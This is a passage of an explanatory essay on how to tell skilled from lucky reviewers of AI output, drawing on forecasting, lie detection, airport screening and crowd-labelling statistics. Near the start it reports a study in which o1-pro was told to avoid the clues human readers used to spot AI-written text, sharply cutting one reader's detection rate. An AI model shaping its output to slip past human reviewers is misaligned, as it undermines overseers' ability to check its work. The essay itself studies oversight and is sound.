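The bail study found that the differences lasted. Angelova and colleagues split each court judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and compared performance in the two halves for the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each. The correlation was 0.64. This isn't directly comparable to the year-to-year correlation of 0.65 among forecasters, because the researchers had already corrected the bail figure for statistical noise. Judges whose earlier cases suggested they would do 1 percentage point worse than the algorithm did about 0.7 points worse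 in their later cases, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.2.

The court judges worked with the same version of the algorithm throughout, whereas the readers of AI-written text had to deal with a new kind of AI partway through. The first three batches used two ordinary models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last two used o1-pro, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers. In the final batch, the researchers also told o1-pro to avoid the clues that the five readers had said they looked for. The published percentages give these counts for the five frequent users:

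| Reader | AI articles caught, first three batches (of 90) | False alarms (of 90) | AI articles caught, last two batches (of 60) | False alarms (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 1 | 56 | 9 |
| 2 | 79 | 12 | 53 | 6 |
| 3 | 84 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 86 | 9 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 84 | 2 | 56 | 0 |

After three batches, readers 3 and 5 had identical records. Reader 5 then caught 56 of the next 60 AI articles, while reader 3 caught 5. Reader 3 had come to treat informal language, such as contractions and slang, as a sign of a human author, and o1-pro used a lot of it. No one could have predicted from the two readers' earlier scores which of them would fail, but their written explanations might have offered a hint, because they showed which clues each reader relied on. An employer who tests reviewers on one AI model should therefore test them again when the model changes.

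## How can skill be told from luck?

Suppose a company has 200 people reviewing AI output. It plants 20 errors in the output each person reviews and counts how many they catch. Suppose also that all 200 are equally skilled and would each catch 60% of errors in the long run. Their scores will still differ by chance. About three-quarters will catch between 10 and 14 errors, but about three people will catch 17 or more and about four will catch seven or fewer. The company might promote the three and retrain the four, even though they are all equally skilled.

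Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, distinguish performance, which is someone's record in a particular contest, from skill, the lasting ability behind it. If two basketball players play one-on-one twice, they will almost certainly finish with different scores, even though neither has become a better player in between. The simplest model of this is:

observed score = true level + luck

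With scores from many people, a company can estimate how much of the variation comes from skill and how much from luck, though nobody can split a single score this way.

### How much of a score to believe

Now suppose that the 200 reviewers do differ. Their true catch rates still average 60%, but with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them lie between 50% and 70%. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences. It is also the correlation to expect between people's scores on two tests of the same kind. With n planted errors per person:

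reliability = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.23/n)

The 0.01 is the variance of the reviewers' true catch rates (0.1 squared). The 0.23 is the variance that luck adds to the result for a single error, averaged over the reviewers. Its effect on the overall score shrinks as the test includes more errors. With 20 errors, reliability is about 0.47, so slightly more than half of the variation in scores comes from luck.

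A reviewer who caught 18 of the 20 errors scored 90%, but 90% is a poor estimate of that person's true catch rate. A better one moves the score towards the average:

best estimate = average + reliability × (score − average) = 60% + 0.47 × 30 points = about 74%

Statisticians call this shrinkage. It amounts to adding 23 imaginary errors to everyone's record and assuming they caught 60% of them, the average rate. The reviewer then has 31.8 catches out of 43, which is again 74%. Even this estimate is rough, as the reviewer's true rate could easily be anywhere from 60% to the mid-80s.

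Scores from a longer test need less shrinkage. To reach a reliability of 0.8, the company would need about 92 errors per reviewer, but this number depends heavily on how much the reviewers really differ in skill.

| Standard deviation of true catch rates | Reliability with 20 errors | Best estimate for someone who scored 90% | Errors needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.17 | 65% | 380 |
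| 10 points | 0.47 | 74% | 92 |
| 15 points | 0.67 | 80% | 39 |

Errors are rare in most real work. If one output in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer has to read about 9,200 outputs to encounter 92 errors. At two minutes each, that takes nearly eight weeks of full-time reading, and someone else has to determine which outputs were wrong.

False alarms are much easier to measure than missed errors. After 1,000 outputs, a reviewer has seen about 990 sound ones and ten faulty ones. Luck will typically shift a false alarm rate of 10% by about one point, but a catch rate of 60% by about 15 points. A manager therefore soon learns who flags too many sound outputs, but may take years to learn who misses errors. This is a good reason to plant errors, because otherwise the company will tend to judge reviewers on their false alarms.

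### Regression to the mean

When true catch rates vary by 10 points, about 11 of the 200 reviewers will catch 17 or more of the 20 errors, averaging about 88%. If the company tests these 11 again with new errors, they will average only about 73%. The drop is due to regression to the mean rather than complacency. People with very high scores tend to be both skilled and lucky, and their luck doesn't carry over to the next test.

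The same thing happens to the lowest scorers. About 14 people will catch seven errors or fewer, averaging 31%, and on a second test they will average about 46%. If the company sends them on a training course between the two tests, the course will seem to have raised their catch rate by 15 points even if it taught them nothing. (The same effect can make AI help seem to benefit the weakest radiologists most.) To measure what the course did, the company would have to compare them with equally low scorers who didn't take it.

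The 11 top scorers still do 13 points better than average on the second test. If there were no differences in skill, they would fall back to the average of 60%, so their regression to the mean doesn't show that they lacked skill. The best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project likewise stayed well ahead in their second season, which is evidence that some of their lead came from skill.

### Testing the test

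The company doesn't know that the true standard deviation is 10 points, so it has to estimate reliability from the scores, which it can do in several ways.

The quickest way to tell skill from luck is to look at the spread of scores. If all 200 reviewers were equally good, their scores on a 20-error test would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, from luck alone. If their true skill also varied, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation of their scores would be nearly 15. A spread no wider than luck would produce suggests that the test has detected little or no difference in skill.

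Another way is to split each person's test into two halves, for example the odd-numbered and even-numbered errors, and see whether people who did well on one half also did well on the other. Here the correlation between the halves (r) should be about 0.303. Each half has only ten errors, so this understates the reliability of the full test. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for the difference in length:

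reliability of the full test = 2r / (1 + r) = 0.606 / 1.303 = about 0.47

If 200 reviewers were equally skilled, the correlation between halves would usually lie within 0.14 of zero, so a correlation of 0.30 would be clear evidence of real differences in skill. The same correlation among only ten reviewers would be almost no evidence of such differences.

A split-half test can still mislead, because both halves come from the same sitting. Someone who was tired that day will do badly on both, and this will look like a lasting lack of skill. Testing people again weeks later, with different errors to find, avoids the problem.

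However, no form of repetition can show which trait is stable. Catch rates could be highly reliable just because some reviewers always have a lower threshold than others, so the company needs to run the same checks on d′.

### When judges see different items

All of this assumes that everyone gets equally difficult errors. In practice one reviewer may get obvious mistakes and another subtle ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each person together. In a common version, the chance that a person catches an error is:

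chance of a catch = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the error and a is how sharply the error separates stronger people from weaker ones. When θ equals b, the person has a 50% chance of catching the error. Psychologists call a the item's "discrimination", but unlike d′, it describes the item rather than the judge.

In an invented example, easy errors have a difficulty of −1.5, hard ones have a difficulty of 1.5, and a is always 1. Judge E has an ability of 0 and Judge F has an ability of 1.

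| | Chance of catching an easy error | Chance of catching a hard error | Errors in the test | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge E | 82% | 18% | 16 easy, 4 hard | 69% |
| Judge F | 92% | 38% | 4 easy, 16 hard | 49% |

F is better at catching both kinds of error but should score 20 points lower. A company that knew the difficulty of each error could correct for this.

The value of a matters too. Take two people with abilities of −0.5 and 0.5, and an error with a difficulty of 0. If a is 2, their chances of catching it are 27% and 73%. If a is 0.3, their chances are 46% and 54%, so the result is only weak evidence of which of them is better. A test that uses errors with high values of a, at about the right difficulty, can therefore be shorter than one that uses errors chosen at random. But the company first needs many people to try to catch each error, so that it can estimate a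 and b.

Himmelstein and colleagues tried this on forecasters in a tournament that IARPA ran in 2018 and 2019, the successor to the one the Good Judgment Project won. In the first season, 326 volunteers made at least five forecasts each, choosing freely from 188 questions. Their scores depended on when they forecast as well as on how hard their questions were. Forecasting gets easier as a question's closing date approaches, so someone who always forecast late would look more skilled than they were.

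The researchers scored each forecaster in three ways. The simplest score compared a person's forecasts with other people's on the same questions. The second also adjusted for when forecasts were made. The third used a version of item response theory that adjusted for timing and gave more weight to questions that separated good forecasters from poor ones. The researchers then used scores from the first 80 questions to predict how accurate each person would be on the rest, in statistical models that also included people's activity and background. The models accounted for 34% of the differences in later accuracy with the simplest score, 41% with the timing adjustment and 57% with item response theory.

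In the second season, with 547 paid online workers and scores from 200 questions, the figures were closer together, at 41%, 48% and 53%. When Himmelstein and colleagues tested their predictions on a separate set of questions, item response theory did no better in either season than the simpler adjustment for timing, though both beat the simplest score. The simpler adjustment takes seconds to compute, while item response theory can take an hour or more. Most organisations would lose little by using the simpler adjustment, as long as they account for item difficulty in some way.

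### The lie detection wizards

Researchers on lie detection have argued for years about whether a group of top scorers was skilled or lucky. Most people are bad at telling from behaviour whether someone is lying. O'Sullivan (2013), in *Is Le Mot Juste?*, cites an average accuracy of 54.3% among more than 20,000 people, where guessing would give about 50%. But Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank reported in *A Few Can Catch a Liar* that two law-enforcement groups and a group of clinical psychologists were highly accurate at judging videos of people who lied or told the truth about their opinions. Luck is a poor explanation for a whole group's high average, because individuals' good and bad luck mostly cancels out.

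Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman also searched for exceptional people, whom they called "wizards". A wizard had to score at least 80% on two of three video tests, which covered lies about opinions, a theft and feelings. They eventually found 50 wizards.

Bond and Uysal (2007), in *On Lie Detection “Wizards”*, argued that chance could explain the wizards. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Each test had only ten items, and a person who guesses has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. The chance of doing so on at least two of the three tests is about 0.9%, so if 10,000 people took all three and guessed every answer, about 86 would qualify as wizards. The expected number in practice depends on how many people took the second and third tests, but a search that covers thousands of people will turn up some lucky guessers.

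O'Sullivan rejected this explanation. The 2013 chapter notes that the wizards scored at least two standard deviations above the mean, but in a large enough group some people will score that high by luck alone. The chapter also reports that none of the thousands of college students the researchers examined met the standard. This is better evidence against luck, because lucky guessers should turn up among students too. If 3,000 students had taken all three tests and guessed, about 26 would have qualified. However, the argument is much weaker if most students took only one test.

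O'Sullivan's best evidence is a difference between professions.

| Wizards | Lies about opinions | Lies about a theft | Lies about feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 police professionals | 88% | 88% | 69% |
| 10 therapists and psychologists | 89% | 61% | 82% |

The high scores on their own are weak evidence of skill, because people had to score highly on two tests to get into the table. But lucky guessers would have been as likely to do badly on one test as on another, whatever their job. The police did worst on the test about feelings, and the therapists on the one about the theft. This suggests that experience helps people spot the kinds of lies they deal with at work. It doesn't show that any particular wizard has a general gift for catching liars.

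In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, Bond and DePaulo (2008) pooled many studies and compared the spread in people's accuracy with the spread that luck alone would produce. The actual spread was no wider, and the best judges scored no higher than luck would predict. People did differ reliably in how inclined they were to believe others, which in signal detection theory is a difference in threshold, but their discrimination was about the same.

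O'Sullivan objected that most of the judges in these studies were students with little experience or motivation, judging trivial lies that gave the liars no reason to be nervous. If a video contains no clue that someone is lying, even an expert can only guess. Bond and DePaulo published a reply, but the objection has some merit, because a meta-analysis can't detect skill if the tests it combines can't reveal it.

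The method also has trouble detecting rare experts. Suppose that one person in 400 is right 85% of the time and everyone else is right 54% of the time. On a 20-item test, these experts would raise the standard deviation of scores only from about 11.1 to 11.2 percentage points. Bond and DePaulo's result is therefore strong evidence against large differences in skill among ordinary people, but it could easily have missed a few experts.

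Testing the apparent wizards again on new material can show whether they were skilled or lucky. Two correctional officers who scored over 80% in one set of tests later scored 90% in another, which is encouraging, but they are only two people. The evidence on ordinary people is mixed. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students judged videos in two sessions a week apart. Their scores were highly consistent between sessions when they watched children answer yes-or-no questions about something the children might have done wrong, but had no significant correlation when they watched adults give true or invented accounts. Further experiments ruled out several explanations for the difference, including the age of the liars and the type of interview.

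Longer tests of the same kind might not help if they measure the wrong skill. A team led by Tim Levine argues that nearly all lie detection research has had people watch passively for signs of lying, whereas a real interrogator asks strategic questions to draw out the truth (reported in Jarrett, 2014, *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*). Someone could be excellent at such questioning and only average at watching videos.

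### Why forecasting is different

Forecasting researchers had far more evidence about each person. Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people, or about 200 each. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that the Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters on the results of a whole season, which generally lasted about nine months. A candidate wizard gave at most 30 verdicts across the three tests. Each verdict also gave less information, because a yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong, while a probability also shows how sure the forecaster was.

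The tasks also differ. A forecaster can spend weeks reading about a question, so effort and knowledge can improve accuracy a lot. Someone trying to spot a lie in a short video has only the speaker's words and behaviour, and most of the behaviours researchers have studied have little or no connection with lying. When everyone's accuracy is close to chance, people can't differ much. If people's true accuracy in lie detection had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a test would need about 2,500 videos per person to reach a reliability of 0.8.

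Reviewing AI output can resemble either task. A reviewer who can look up a figure in the original table is more like the forecaster, while one who must judge from the wording alone whether an answer is honest is more like the person watching a video. A company should therefore check the reliability of scores separately for each kind of review before it promotes anyone based on them.

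## Can good judges be picked before they have a track record?

A company hiring reviewers can't ask every applicant to look for 92 planted errors. It usually has a CV, an interview and perhaps an hour for a test. Researchers have studied how well such information predicts performance in forecasting and in airport security, two fields where records show who was right.

### Traits and credentials

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, compared predictors of accuracy among 515 people who had forecast alone in the Good Judgment Project. They split each person's questions into two random halves, then checked how well that person's record on one half, or their answers to tests and questionnaires, predicted their error on the other half. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that, of two forecasters picked at random, the one who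 scores better on that measure is also the more accurate, assuming that the measure and the error both follow bell curves.

| Measure | Correlation with error on other questions | Chance of picking the better of two forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Past error | 0.74 | 77% |
| Distance from the crowd's forecast | 0.60 | 70% |
| Size of updates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Fluid intelligence | −0.27 | 59% |
| Open-minded thinking | −0.10 | 53% |
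| Advanced degree | 0.01 | 50% |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 50% |

A positive correlation here means that people who scored higher on a measure tended to make larger errors. People tended to make larger errors on one set of questions if they had been inaccurate on the other set, if their forecasts were far from the crowd's, or if they changed their forecasts by large amounts. People who did well on tests of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) tended to make smaller errors.

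Both halves of the questions came from the same period, so the 0.74 correlation doesn't show how long accuracy lasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein put the correlation from one season to the next at about 0.45, well below the 0.65 in Tetlock and Gardner's book. At 0.45, last season's scores would identify the better of two forecasters about 65% of the time.

Before someone has made any forecasts, a company can measure only their intelligence, open-mindedness, education and self-rated expertise, the four weakest predictors in the table. A short trial period helps a lot, because the company can measure how far a person's forecasts are from the crowd's and how large their updates are before any question resolves. Atanasov and Himmelstein also fitted a statistical model that drops any measure that doesn't improve the predictions enough. Without data on outcomes, the model relied mostly on how close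 people's first forecasts were to the crowd's. It gave intelligence a very small weight and dropped education, political knowledge, open-mindedness and self-rated expertise.

Intelligence may matter more among ordinary employees than among these volunteers. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that a tournament limited to people with an IQ above 140 would probably show little connection between IQ and accuracy, because the entrants would differ so little in IQ. In IARPA's later tournament, scores on a number-series completion test had a correlation of −0.15 with error among volunteers and −0.30 among paid online workers. The workers' accuracy scores were also more reliable, which strengthens any correlation, so a wider range of ability may explain only part of the difference. Employment rules can limit the use of intelligence tests, but cost need not be an obstacle, because freely available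 tests predicted accuracy as well as a set that included commercial ones.

Credentials are a poor guide to good judgment in other fields too. Doctors who worked on a clinical trial were no better than outside observers at predicting whether the treatment would work. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, the more famous ones tended to be more overconfident.

That research also popularized the distinction between "foxes", who draw on many perspectives, and "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea. The foxes were better calibrated. But in the Good Judgment Project, the questionnaire that sorts people into foxes and hedgehogs did not significantly predict accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein suspect that such questionnaires become less useful as people learn which answers make them look good. Job applicants have an even stronger reason to give those answers.

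### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Tests can predict accuracy much better when they require the same kind of thinking as the job. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions.

Some of the reasoning tasks come from ordinary intelligence tests, such as completing a series of numbers or shapes. Others concern probability. One tests whether large numbers mislead people into drawing from a bowl with 8 winning tickets in 100 when a bowl with 1 in 10 offers better odds. Another tests how people revise a probability after seeing evidence. In a classic version, one bag holds 70% red chips and another holds 30%, and the researcher picks a bag at random. If the researcher then draws a red chip, the chance that it came from the mostly red bag is 70%. If the researcher puts the chip back and draws red again, the chance rises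 to 84%. Sensitivity to base rates (how common something is in general) and skill at this kind of updating predicted accuracy even after the researchers accounted for more traditional measures of intelligence.

The forecasting questions ask about figures that someone publishes regularly. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, give the example of how much US food prices would change over the 12 months to May 2024. To compare errors about petrol prices with errors about percentages, they divide each error by how much that figure has varied in the past:

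scaled error = (forecast − outcome) / historical standard deviation

If someone forecasts a rise of 3%, the actual rise is 2%, and the historical standard deviation is 2 percentage points, the scaled error is 0.5.

In the latest version of the paper, the test explains 75% of the variation in people's forecasting accuracy, which corresponds to picking the better of two forecasters about 83% of the time. In an earlier version, the full test explained a little over 60% and the reasoning tasks alone only about 40%, which correspond to about 78% and 72%. The real questions therefore add a good deal, but an employer can't score them until they resolve, so one that wants a result the same day can use only the reasoning tasks.

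### Screening out and picking out

In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues looked for ways to shorten the reasoning part. Their data came from a pilot with 170 people recruited on Facebook and a larger study with 1,194.

| Reasoning tests | Median time | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| All tests, pilot | 103 minutes | about −0.70 |
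| Eight of the more informative tests, pilot | 38 minutes | −0.67 |
| Six quick and informative tests, pilot | 17 minutes | −0.61 |
| All tests, larger study | not given | about −0.67 |

These correlations are far stronger than the −0.27 for intelligence in the Good Judgment Project. The longer set of tests probably explains part of the difference, and a wider range of ability among people who hadn't volunteered for a long tournament may explain some of it too. The forecasting task was also different. Participants in the pilot answered 15 survey questions, all about figures that change over time, and didn't have months to follow the news and revise their forecasts. Habits that helped people in the Good Judgment Project had less chance to matter, so the reasoning tests may predict long-term forecasting less well.

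Merkle and colleagues also simulated an adaptive test, in which a computer updates its estimate of a person's ability after each task and then picks the task that should reveal the most about someone at that level. Adapting the test was of limited use because the computer chose nearly the same order for almost everyone. An employer could instead give all applicants the best tasks in a fixed order and stop after about an hour, since the correlation with accuracy levelled off at that point.

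A more serious limitation is that most of the tasks reveal more about weak forecasters than about strong ones. The reason is easiest to see in the item response model for tests with right and wrong answers, where each item provides this much information about a person:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

P is the person's chance of getting the item right, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger people from weaker ones. The standard error of the person's estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Suppose a test has ten easy items, each with a difficulty of −1 and an a of 2, and abilities in the population have a standard deviation of 1.

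| Person's ability | Chance of getting each item right | Total information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (weak) | 50% | 10 | 0.3 |
| +1 (strong) | 98% | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The test measures a weak person's skill fairly precisely but barely separates a strong person from an exceptional one, since both will get nearly everything right. Merkle and colleagues use a different formula because their tasks produce scores rather than single right or wrong answers, but the principle is the same.

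The Forecasting Proficiency Test has a similar weakness. Two-thirds of the superforecasters who took it scored above the 75th percentile. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 20 of them are superforecasters. If those 20 score like the superforecasters in the study, a company that keeps the top quarter of applicants will keep about 13 of them among 250 people and reject the other seven. The company would still need a track record to tell which of the 250 are superforecasters.

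The test looks better for assembling a good group. People who scored in the top 20% forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, so a company that needs 100 capable forecasters may lose little by relying on the test. The same should apply to reviewers of AI output. A test made of obvious mistakes can screen out people who would struggle, but to find the best reviewers, a company needs a test with mistakes that most good reviewers miss.

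### Hiring airport screeners

The work of airport security officers is closer to reviewing AI output. They look at X-ray images of bags, nearly all of them harmless, and at busy times have about four seconds to decide whether a bag needs a search. At many airports, software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and records whether the officer notices, so managers can compare officers' test scores with their performance on the job.

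One hiring test for airport screeners, the X-Ray Object Recognition Test, shows applicants 256 black-and-white images of bags for four seconds each. Half contain a gun or a knife, which people can recognise without training. The images vary in how cluttered the bag is, how much other objects cover the weapon, and the angle of the weapon. *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening* (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, 2006) compared 86 screeners' test scores with their detection of planted threats over 17 months of work. The correlation was 0.41, which means the test would identify the better of two screeners about 63% of the time. The test scores and the measure of detection at work both counted false alarms as well as catches.

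But these 86 people were already working as screeners, so the correlation doesn't show that a test taken before hiring predicts later performance. To examine this, Hardmeier and colleagues compared 101 screeners whom an employer had chosen partly on their test results with 453 hired under an older procedure. Both groups took another test, which covered all kinds of prohibited items. The first group did significantly better, although they had only about a year's experience and the others had nearly ten on average.

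The newer screeners may have done better for reasons other than how they were hired. They were 35 years old on average, while the others were 49. According to the published statistics, the method of hiring accounts for about 28% of the variation in scores before adjusting for age and experience, but only about 7% of the variation that remains afterward. The employer also hired the two groups at different times, so differences in training or in the pool of applicants could explain some of the remaining gap. A fairer trial would test all applicants, hire some regardless of their scores, and see who did best a year later.

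*Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018) reports similar evidence from the United States. Officers of the Transportation Security Administration, who also already had the job, inspected 72 simulated bags on a tablet. Those who did better were also faster and more accurate at real checkpoints.

Questionnaires do less well, but some are still useful. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people's attitudes to AI helped to predict who would catch its errors. *XRIndex* describes a short questionnaire, based on an existing scale for attention to detail, that explains up to 7% of the variation in how well people detect threats in X-rays. That is about as much as intelligence explained among the 515 forecasters. But a questionnaire is easier to fake than a test of finding knives in cluttered bags, because an applicant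 who wants the job can easily claim to be attentive to detail.

### Does the skill carry over?

Irving and Askell hoped that people who judge well in one domain would also judge well in others. Evidence from airports suggests that this depends on how similar the tasks are. Among the 453 screeners, scores on the gun-and-knife test correlated at 0.61 with scores on the test of all prohibited items, but at only 0.27 with scores on a quiz about airport security rules.

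Even two search tasks can require different abilities. In *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues (2019) gave 128 students and 112 professional screeners an X-ray task and a standard laboratory task, finding a perfectly formed T among Ls and misshapen Ts. The abilities behind the two tasks overlapped only slightly. The professionals did better than the students on the X-rays, even though they scored lower on a test of abstract reasoning. They had been both selected and trained, so their lead could come from either. Still, an airport that hired on reasoning scores alone might well have preferred the students.

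Forecasting skill seems to carry over between fields somewhat better. In the figures that Atanasov and Himmelstein collected from Tetlock's study of experts, calibration within an expert's specialty had a correlation of 0.39 with calibration outside it. (A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time.) The correlation was 0.31 for the ability to tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Someone who knew only how two experts had done in their own fields would therefore pick the better forecaster in other fields about 60% of the time.

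A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity provides a harder test, because most superforecasters had earned their title on questions about politics and economics. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, though that is too few questions to rule out a modest difference. This is encouraging for Irving and Askell, since general forecasting skill seems to have made up for a lack of specialist knowledge. But both groups underestimated progress in AI, so neither a forecasting record nor expertise was enough on the subject that matters most for AI oversight.

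General skill at weighing evidence may therefore carry over to new subjects, but skill at spotting a particular kind of fault carries over much less. A company that hires people to review code should test them on code and not assume that its best code reviewers will also be best at reviewing medical advice.

### Can training create it?

Selection matters more if an hour's training can't turn just anyone into a good judge. The best evidence on forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, which assigned its training at random. The training covered probabilistic reasoning, common biases and, as AI Impacts notes, the "outside view", which means starting from how often similar events have happened. Among people who worked alone, the training closed only about 15% of the gap to the superforecasters in the middle weeks of a question.

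Optional training can look more effective than it is, because keen people are more likely to take it. In IARPA's later tournament, forecasters who completed an optional module were 0.42 standard deviations more accurate than those who didn't. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the researchers, who also had experimental data, attributed most of this difference to the training itself. An employer without such data can't tell how much of the difference comes from the training and how much from the kind of person who signs up for it.

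Hardmeier and colleagues distinguish two skills in airport screening. Screeners can learn what prohibited items look like in an X-ray, but the researchers think training only partly improves the ability to cope with clutter, overlap and odd angles. Their hiring test uses familiar weapons because it is meant to measure this second skill, which employers can't easily teach.

In an experiment by McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, reported in *Visual skills in airport-security screening*, participants spent five sessions looking for knives in X-ray images of cluttered bags. They became faster and better at telling which bags contained knives. Recordings of their eye movements showed that they had become better at recognising a knife when they looked at it, but no better at scanning the bags. The improvement in recognition was partly specific to the knives they had practised on.

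Reviewers of AI output may learn in the same way. If a company trains them on known types of error, it should leave some types out of the course but include them in the test. Otherwise a high score may only mean that reviewers can recognise the mistakes they have just studied.

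## Can good judges be found when nobody knows the right answers?

Employers need to know which reviewers are catching real errors, but nobody has marked those errors in advance. One solution is to add items with known answers. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. In data labelling, *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* describes an app that similarly scores people on images with known answers and gives daily rewards based on the results.

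### Planted errors

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software was set to put a threat into about 3% of bags. In the first six months, 93 planted threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, and 357 for a reliability of 0.9. In the last six months, it took about twice as many, 189 and 728, because screeners were catching more of the threats and so their scores differed less. They may have become better at finding weapons or learned to recognise the software's images.

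Screeners' scores on planted threats predicted who would catch real ones. The airport regularly sent people through security with prohibited items, and screeners caught 79% of the items carried in bags. When a screener's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a catch were about 1.5 times as high, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the planted ones. Planted errors can therefore show which reviewers are better, but not how many real errors they catch. Screeners also stop many bags for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid, so the airport had no usable false alarm rates and Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate d′.

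Planted threats often look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images with planted threats. They found a visible flaw or an implausible scene in 34% of the images, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun in plain view on top of a purse. A screener could therefore get a good score by learning to spot bad editing. Similarly, a bug that an engineer adds to AI-written code may stand out because the engineer writes in a different style from the AI.

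Planting errors also changes what people look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for letters that appeared in only 10% of displays. They found more of these letters when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target and gave feedback on those displays. With two possible targets, T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at shapes resembling the planted letter but did not inspect more of the display.

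A company that mostly plants mistyped figures may therefore train its reviewers to find mistyped figures, then conclude that they are good at finding errors in general. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people were far better at catching apparent typing mistakes than errors that broke the task's definitions. A company also cannot plant a kind of error that nobody there has thought of.

### What agreement reveals

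Judges' verdicts contain some information about their accuracy even when no item has a known answer. On a yes/no case, two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, and they are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they will agree on this share of cases:

a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

*Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) uses this relationship to estimate the error rates of online workers. It can be rearranged as:

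2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

A judge's edge over guessing is 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Two judges give one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough to solve for them, but three judges give three equations with three unknowns.

| Pair | Agreement | 2a − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Judges 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
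| Judges 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two values that involve Judge 1 and dividing by the third gives the square of Judge 1's edge, which is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The edge is therefore 0.8, and Judge 1's accuracy is 90%. The same method gives an accuracy of 80% for Judge 2 and 70% for Judge 3.

But 0.64 also has a negative square root, −0.8, so judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with one another exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) rules out the lower accuracies by assuming that every worker does better than chance, which can't be proved from agreement alone.

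The method also needs many shared items. With 50 items, an agreement rate of 62% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If chance lowered the observed rate to 55%, the formula would give Judge 1 an impossible accuracy of 112%.

A further assumption is that each judge is as accurate on faulty items as on sound ones. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, derived a more general formula, which *Active Semi-supervised Transfer Learning (ASTL) for Offline BCI Calibration* (2018), a paper on brain–computer interfaces, restates. If +1 stands for "sound" and −1 for "faulty", then:

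covariance of two judges' verdicts = (1 − b²)(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)

Here π is the average of a judge's accuracy on faulty items and on sound ones, and b is the share of sound items minus the share of faulty ones. When half the items are faulty, b is 0 and 1 − b² is 1. When 5% are faulty, b is 0.9 and 1 − b² is 0.19, so judges with the same skill produce less than a fifth as much covariance as they would if half the items were faulty. A company whose reviewers see mostly good work will therefore need far more items to distinguish better reviewers from worse ones.

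### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published an algorithm that extends this idea to any number of judges and possible answers, even if each judge sees only some of the items. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey, calls the move from majority voting to models of this kind a milestone. For reviewers who flag or pass items, it works like this:

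1. Start with the votes. If two of three reviewers flag an item, treat it as 67% likely to be faulty.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate each reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate, as well as the share of all items that are faulty.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each item is faulty, so that the more accurate reviewers count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

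Suppose that half of all items are faulty, and that the algorithm has reached accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% for the three judges. Judge 1 flags an item and the other two pass it. Step 3 multiplies together how much more likely each verdict is for a faulty item than for a sound one:

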